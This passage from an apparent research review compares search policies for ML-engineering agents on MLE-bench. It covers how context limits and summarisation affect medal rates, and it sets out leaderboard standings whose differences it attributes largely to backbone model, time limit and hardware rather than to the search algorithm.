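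Both experiments are therefore consistent with the idea that building on earlier programs helps more as the budget grows, but neither shows that this benefit requires a sophisticated policy. The AIRA2 team didn't compare evolution with greedy search on eight GPUs, and the Apple and EPFL team didn't run Malena for longer than a day or on more than one GPU.

The evidence that search helps weaker models is mixed. MLEvolve beat Malena on Gemma 4, and MCTS beat Gome on the three weakest models. But in the AIRA-dojo experiments with DeepSeek-R1, which is also weak by the standards of late 2026, the search policy made little difference. On Gemma 4, independent attempts also beat the single session by 4.0 percentile points, although they won fewer medals. Weak models may simply do better with short prompts and frequent fresh starts, which a harness can provide without a search algorithm.

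An outer record becomes necessary when the work no longer fits in one session. The team tested this by limiting GLM 5.2 to 64,000 tokens of context instead of a million, on ten tasks with four runs each. Whenever the session reached the limit, which happened between 3 and 63 times per run, the harness replaced most of the transcript with a summary, removing about three-quarters of the text. The medal rate fell from 57.5% to 50.0% and the percentile rank from 77.1 to 73.5. Both drops are in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

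Searches that run for weeks or on several machines would lose more in this way. A tree of saved programs would help, because it keeps exact code and scores that a summary might leave out. But an agent could also keep this record in ordinary files, as AiScientist does, and decide for itself which program to return to. So even if a search needs a lasting record, it doesn't necessarily need UCT to choose among the saved programs.

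### What the MLE-bench standings can show

In mid-April 2026, PiEvolve and MLEvolve were tied for third place on Chan and colleagues' public leaderboard, behind the two entries that used leaked test labels. The newest entry was from February, and Du and colleagues have since published a better result for MLEvolve with a newer backbone. The table lists both PiEvolve entries and some of those below them.

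| Agent | Main backbone | Time limit | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24 hours | 61.3% |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 hours | 59.6% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 hours | 56.4% |
| PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 12 hours | 52.0% |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 hours | 35.1% |
| AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 hours | 31.6% |
| R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 24 hours | 22.4% |
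| AIDE | o1-preview | 24 hours | 17.1% |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 24 hours | 8.6% |
| AIDE | Llama 3.1 405B | 24 hours | 3.3% |

The backbone model and time limit also affect these scores, so the large gap between MLEvolve's graph search and AIDE's greedy policy can't be attributed to the search algorithm alone. AIDE's entries range from 3.3% to 17.1% depending on the backbone, and doubling the time limit added 9.3 points for PiEvolve. Both effects are larger than any difference between search policies in the AIRA-dojo experiments.

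Hardware matters too, but the leaderboard doesn't list it. Zhang and colleagues list an A10 GPU for AIDE, an H200 for AIRA-dojo and a V100 for Gome. When they reran ML-Master with DeepSeek-R1 on a V100 instead of an A100, its medal rate was 22.7%, below the 29.3% Liu and colleagues had reported. Zhang and colleagues also barred the agent from using outside information, so the slower GPU may not explain the whole drop. Some other agents on the leaderboard could search the web or use prepared collections of solutions.

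MLEvolve and PiEvolve are a closer match because both mainly used Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Given 12 hours each, MLEvolve scored 9.3 points higher. But PiEvolve also used GPT-5 for some of its work, and the two agents differ in prompts and memory as well as search.

A fair ranking of search policies would require the same backbone, operators, hardware and time for each policy. Testing four policies on all 75 tasks, with the ten runs per task that Toledo and colleagues recommend as a minimum, would take 72,000 GPU-hours. At the A100 prices the Apple and EPFL team quotes, that would cost between $72,000 and $255,000 before model fees.
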